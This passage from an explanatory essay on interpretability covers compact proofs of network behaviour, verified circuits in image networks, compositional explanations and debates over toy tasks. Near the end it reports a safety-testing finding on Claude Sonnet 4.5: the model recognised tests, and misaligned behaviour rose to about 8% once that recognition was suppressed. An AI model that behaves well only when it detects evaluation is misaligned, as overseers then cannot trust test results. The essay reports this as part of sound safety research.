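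The cubic strategy depends on a task in which a few simple sequences can stand in for all the others. But in ordinary text, the next word can depend on any combination of the words before it, and a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a passage.

The strategy also benefited from the network having only one layer and one attention head, so information either passes through the head or goes around it. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. At every layer, information can pass through any one of the heads or go around them all, which gives 13¹², or about 23 trillion, routes from input to output. This count excludes the MLP layers, which cannot be split into routes in the same way.

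Gross described a different plan to Filan, based on a tool called a crosscoder. This is a sparse autoencoder trained on the internal states of all the layers at once, so that it turns each text into a list of active features. The proof would go roughly as follows:

1. Run the model on every text in a dataset and store the features that the crosscoder finds.
2. Compute the model's answers from the stored features alone, which skips all the layers in between. This gives the accuracy that the crosscoder implies.
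3. Compare the stored features with the actual input at the first layer, to see how far apart they are.
4. Bound how much that difference could grow on its way to the output.

If the verifier did the last step separately for each text, it would take at least as much computation as running the model. The step takes little computation if the features do not affect one another, because the verifier can then run each feature through the network once and combine the results.

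However, features affect one another. Suppose one feature adds 3 to a ReLU neuron's input and another adds −3. Run separately, they produce outputs of 3 and 0, which add up to 3, but together they produce 0. A network whose features never interacted could not add modulo p, because only the ReLU combines the two inputs. The verifier would therefore need to bound the interactions, which include much of what the model computes. This fits Gross's remark that the nonlinear parts of a network seem the hardest to compress.

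The plan would also cover only the texts in the dataset, on which the researcher has already run the model in step 1, so the proof would not show how the model handles any other text. It could still help evaluate the crosscoder by showing how much of the model's accuracy the crosscoder's features account for. Gross mentions that sampling could reduce the computation needed, but the guarantee would then hold only with some probability.

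Gross considers noise the biggest obstacle. Some of it does nothing anywhere in the network, and he has advised projects that try to remove this kind by further training. The rest comes from circuits that do something useful for other inputs, so nobody can simply delete it. In a high-dimensional space, random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, which keeps such circuits from disturbing one another much. But confirming this for a million features requires calculating about 500 billion dot products, one for each pair.

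Directions chosen by a rule would not need this check. In four dimensions, for instance, one can take the four coordinate axes and (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). The dot product of any two of these eight vectors is 0, ½ or −½, and the same construction extends to spaces with 8, 16 or more dimensions. Gross suggests rearranging trained networks so that what happens to work on average works systematically. This might make proofs feasible, but they would apply to the altered network, which would have to remain as capable as the original.

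In early 2025 Gross said that he had not yet seen anything that looked like a "fundamental total obstacle" to scaling proofs up. The Alignment Research Center does not share his hope for large networks, but it values his team's work as a starting point for alternatives. The published proofs do not settle the disagreement, because they cover only single-layer networks, where errors have little chance to compound.

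### Provable circuits in image networks

The closest transfer so far is to image networks. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use the original network as the standard. They look for a circuit, meaning a subset of the network's parts, that reproduces the network's output when all other parts are set to zero. Researchers usually test a circuit on sample inputs, but Hadad and colleagues require a proof that its output stays within a fixed tolerance of the network's for every input in a continuous region.

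Their program starts with the whole network and tries to remove one part at a time. Each time, it joins the candidate circuit to the full network so that both receive the same image. It then uses an existing verification program, α,β-CROWN, to check whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than the tolerance. If α,β-CROWN proves that they can't, the part stays out.

The regions are small. Each circuit covers three test images of the same kind, along with every image that differs from one of them by at most 0.001 to 0.015 in each pixel value, depending on the task. Here are the average results over at least 100 circuits per task:

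| Images | Parts in the network | Parts kept, tested on samples | Sample-tested circuits that hold over the region | Parts kept, with proof | Time per proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
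| Airport runways | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The proven circuits match the network over the whole region in every case, because the program removes nothing without a proof. Most of the other circuits that match the network on the sample images stop matching it somewhere in the immediate surroundings of those images, and one to three extra parts are enough to prevent this.

Setting the other parts to zero is an arbitrary choice, so Hadad and colleagues also let those parts take any values they could have for nearby images. Circuits found with zeros or averages passed this test only 33% to 63% of the time. Pessimal ablation is meant to remove this same weakness of ordinary ablation.

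Larger regions require larger circuits, and a circuit that contains nearly the whole network explains very little. When each pixel of the digit images could change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the average proven circuit grew to 28.8 of the 31 neurons. For the runway images, a change of 0.01 already required 7.9 of the 8 filters.

For the three classification tasks, the proofs also guarantee only that the circuit's score for the correct class is within 2 or 5 points of the network's, so the circuit could still rank another class first. In addition, a minimal circuit, meaning one from which nothing can be removed, may not be the only one. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network that combines the outputs of six parts with XOR to get x₂. The parts output x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂ and 0. The first part gives x₂ by itself. The second and fourth together also give x₂, and neither can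 be left out, so both circuits are minimal even though they describe different computations.

This work shows that a program can find circuits without expert help and prove something about them. But the circuits only identify which parts matter, not what algorithm those parts carry out, so they don't provide the kind of understanding that shortened the S5 proofs. Exact verification of ReLU networks is also NP-hard, so no known method stays fast in the worst case as networks grow. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification programs are still limited for state-of-the-art models, but point out that the programs are improving quickly.

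Text poses an additional difficulty. A slightly changed photograph is still a photograph, but a slightly changed word vector usually matches no word. A guarantee for small changes to the vectors would therefore mostly cover inputs that no text can produce, and it would not cover replacing one word with another.

### Finding the explanation

Explaining the S5 networks, which have 128 hidden neurons, took expert mathematics, and the explanation still did not fit 45 of the 100 networks. Nobody could repeat this work by hand for a model with billions of weights, so the fourth premise depends on automation.

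Sound verifiers suit automation because a wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee. Gross contrasts this with an early OpenAI project in which one language model labeled the neurons of another, and it was hard to know how far to trust the labels. A program that searches for better explanations can be graded on the length of its proofs and the bounds they establish. The team's slides, Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), ask whether we could build a trustworthy automated pipeline for explanations if artificial general intelligence arrived tomorrow.

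AI systems can now write mathematical proofs that proof assistants accept. They could help most directly with the general argument that a verifier is sound, which both teams proved only by hand. A machine-checked proof would make it safe to use verifiers that no person had written or read closely, as long as people had checked the statement being proved. An AI system could then try hundreds of ways to turn an informal explanation into a verifier. Poor translations seem to have made the bounds in earlier attempts much weaker, so this alone might improve some of them.

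Discovering an explanation differs from proving a theorem. A prover starts from the theorem's statement, whereas Wu and colleagues first had to notice that the neurons were organised around ρ-sets. Skill at proving theorems is therefore only indirect evidence that a system could explain a network. More direct evidence would be tight bounds for the 45 S5 networks that did not fit, or a solution to the 432-parameter AlgZoo challenge. Better AI would strengthen the fourth premise much more than the second or third, because even a perfect searcher cannot find a short proof where none exists.

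A search also needs something to optimise when no accuracy bound is available. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) proposes a measure based on category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how structures compose. It treats a network as a diagram of parts joined by wires. An explanation must describe each part well enough for someone to rebuild its function to within a chosen tolerance, and the shortest such explanation is best. The search may also redraw the diagram without changing what the network computes. In the paper's illustration, a model that recognises animals and their colours looks tangled at first, but redrawing it gives one component for the animal and another for the colour.

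Like compact proofs and surprise accounting, this approach treats understanding as compression, and it could apply to models for which nobody can prove anything. However, it checks the parts one at a time. The whole is exact if every rebuilt part is, but small errors in the parts can compound, so a high score would not guarantee that the explanation predicts the model's behaviour.

### Were the tasks chosen because they are easy?

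Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known version of this complaint in a series of forum posts in 2023. He argued that a task with a simple known solution gives interpretability researchers an unrealistic advantage, since they can guess the mechanism before they look. People use deep learning for problems that they cannot solve by writing a program, so researchers will not be able to guess the mechanisms that matter. He added that researchers rarely explain in their papers how they chose the tasks, so they may have tried several and reported the one that worked. He considered generating hypotheses the hard part, which toy tasks let researchers skip, and he wanted the field to concentrate on automating it. He also doubted that interpretability would contribute much to verification, because tiny changes to an input can make networks behave in unexpected ways.

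Much of this is true for S5 and modular addition, because researchers knew from representation theory what to look for. Success on these tasks is therefore weak evidence for the fourth premise.

Defenders can reply that the tasks serve to test standards of evidence, and need not resemble a language model for that purpose. A method of checking explanations has to be tested where the truth can be established by other means. For example, Casper, a careful critic, praised the 2023 account of modular addition in his posts as thorough enough to leave little room for doubt. Further work by Yip and colleagues on the same easy task showed that the evidence was less conclusive than he had thought.

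The reply is stronger when a method fails on a small network than when it succeeds. If ablations cannot distinguish two explanations in a network with 14,400 possible inputs, there is no reason to trust them to do it in GPT-2. But a verifier that succeeds on S5 may well fail on GPT-2, because the second and third premises become harder to satisfy as networks grow.

The DeepMind team drew a more practical conclusion. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's move from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. The team measures progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests that stand in for the real goal. In a December talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave an example from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had become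 much better at recognising tests. Without needing a full explanation of the model, researchers found that the rate rose to about 8% when they subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from its internal state.

Some readers objected to the change of course. One commenter on the team's post argued that major scientific advances rarely begin with a plan for their use, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that if interpretability methods must beat simpler methods that ignore a model's internals, the methods that survive will be those that improve the score, whether or not they produce any understanding.

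Compact proofs may help, since they provide a score that is hard to improve without understanding the network. Gross told Filan that the project began as an attempt to get proofs and became a way of measuring explanations, because proofs about large models are so hard to obtain. The DeepMind team would still ask whether a better score brings anyone closer to the real goal. For a tighter bound on an S5 network, that depends on whether the methods used to get it also work on networks whose features nobody knew beforehand.
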